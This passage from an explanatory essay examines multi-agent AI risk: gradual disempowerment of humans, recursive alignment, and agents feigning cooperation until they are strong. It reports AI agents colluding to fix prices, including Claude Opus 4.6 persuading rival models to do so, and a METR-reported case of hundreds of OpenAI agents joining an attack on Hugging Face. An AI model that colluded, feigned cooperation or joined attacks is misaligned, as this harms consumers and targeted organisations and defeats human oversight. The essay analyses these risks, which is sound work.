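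This plausibly explains why strong agents would cooperate with one another, but it gives them much less reason to include anyone who has nothing to offer. Readers of the talk objected that AIs' coalitions might leave people out, and one compared them to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements although nobody values them for their own sake. Rough equality is also the condition on Millidge's list that seems least likely to hold between people and advanced AI. He suggests narrowing the gap by connecting human brains directly to AI systems, but the technology doesn't yet exist in the form he needs.

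### Harm that no single agent causes

A society can also decay without anyone taking it over. In 2021 Critch described "robust agent-agnostic processes", which lead to the same result whichever agents take part. In one of his stories, companies hand more and more of their management to AI and trade mainly with one another. Directors who object lose their jobs, and customers leave any company that slows down. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to live.

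The pot game without a fine is a small process of this kind. We can replace any of the four agents with another selfish one, and the total is still 40. But four agents that cared equally about everyone would reach 64, so we can swap agents without changing the total only if their motives are similar. Critch's argument is stronger where competition selects the motives. Suppose two equally rich companies could each grow by 5% a year, but one spends enough on people's welfare to grow by only 4%. Its share of their combined wealth falls from half to 28% after 100 years and to less than 1% after 500. If they grew at 40% and 50% instead, its share would fall below 1% in about 70 years. A law that made both companies spend the same on welfare would remove this disadvantage, provided neither could escape the law or get it repealed.

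In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument about whole societies. They argue that ordinary incentives could cause people to lose their influence over the economy and other important systems, without a hostile AI, a sudden takeover or a single transformative advance. Governments and employers have had to take people into account partly because they needed their work, taxes and cooperation.

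In the four-agent example, suppose technology changes so that agent 4's 10 units add only 4 to the pot, while each of the others' contributions still adds 16. The pot then holds 52 units, or 13 for each agent. Agent 4 used to be able to reduce each of the others' shares by 4 units by withholding its contribution. Now it can reduce them by only 1, and the others would gain 3 each by expelling it. Agent 4 has lost its bargaining power because the others no longer need it, even though nobody has used force against it or become stronger in absolute terms.

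In this situation, owning a share of a booming economy would make humans rich but might not give them the protection some people expect. Suppose capital earns 20% a year, and its human owners spend half of that while other owners reinvest everything. After 25 years, the human owners are about 11 times richer and the other owners about 95 times richer. If each side began with half of all capital, the humans' share has fallen to about 10%. Total welfare could be very high in such a world, but the humans' position would fail the rule-change test because it would depend on ownership rules that they had less and less power to defend.

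*Gradual Disempowerment* argues from incentives, and its call for more data collection acknowledges that the evidence is thin. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while institutions still needed people, people would keep some of their bargaining power. But institutions could go on replacing people with existing systems for years, so a pause in research would not necessarily stop people from losing that power.

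### Whether cooperation spreads by itself

A more hopeful proposal, recursive alignment, starts from the idea that no fixed goal is safe to give an AI. It would instead align each system with the process of reconciling everybody's goals. Its proponents claim that this alignment is an attractor, a state that a system tends to return to after a disturbance. Cooperating agents would form a network, test one another, share information with those they trust and cut off resources from any that tried to seize power. The network would prevent any faction, even a majority, from ruling the others. Once the network held most of the power, even the strongest agents would do better by joining.

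The claim is correct but incomplete, because the same reasoning produces a second attractor in which the network has no members. Suppose joining the network is worth 16*p* units a round to an agent, where *p* is the network's share of all power, and staying outside is worth 8. If the network has more than half of the power, outsiders join and make it more attractive to the rest, but if it has less than half, members leave until nobody remains. The proponents guess that a very wide range of starting points leads to the cooperative attractor, but they don't estimate how wide. They admit that the network needs a supply of aligned agents to get started.

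They also accept an exception for agents that oppose the network and think they can defeat it. In this example, an agent that can get more than 16 units alone stays outside even when everybody else has joined. The same limit made the threat in the pot game useless.

Proponents worry less than most about agents that only pretend to cooperate, because their peers would never stop testing them and keeping up the pretence would be a burden. On this view, it matters only that an agent always acts well. But an agent that behaves well only because others can punish it has no reason to continue once they can't. While it was weak, good behaviour would have been the best strategy whether it was honest or not, so the others can learn little from that behaviour about how it will act when it is strong.

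### Collusion among AI agents

Better communication and monitoring would help AI agents cooperate, whether for everyone's benefit or, equally, in a group working against the rest. Suppose ten buyers each want one item, which they value at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units, and each item costs 2 to make. If competing sellers charge 2, they make no profit and the buyers gain a total of 36. If the sellers agree to charge 6, they make a profit of 20 and the buyers gain 10, so total welfare falls to 30.

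Economists have found that AI agents can arrive at such prices without being told to collude. In work first released in 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on language models set prices in a simulated market. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above. In a 2025 working paper, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that trading programs trained by reinforcement learning could also earn collusive profits without communicating, which leaves no agreement for an investigator to find. Some programs earned these profits by punishing departures from the pattern, much as the agents in the pot game punish lapses. Others learned to avoid aggressive trading after it had gone badly a few times.

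Language models can also collude openly. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending-machine business, had persuaded competing models to fix prices. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so this shows what the model could do under pressure more than what it would normally do. Darius and colleagues list tacit collusion in an electricity market as a risk, but it is a scenario rather than an experimental result.

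These studies involve a handful of agents in artificial markets. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported a larger case in which about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face that July.

Collusion also makes it hard to know how strong anyone is. In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, four members with equal power form a self-enforcing group because no three of them can trust one another after expelling the fourth. If three of the members are copies of one program and always act together, the fourth loses that protection. The three are then a single agent with three quarters of the power, although the group still appears to have four equal members.
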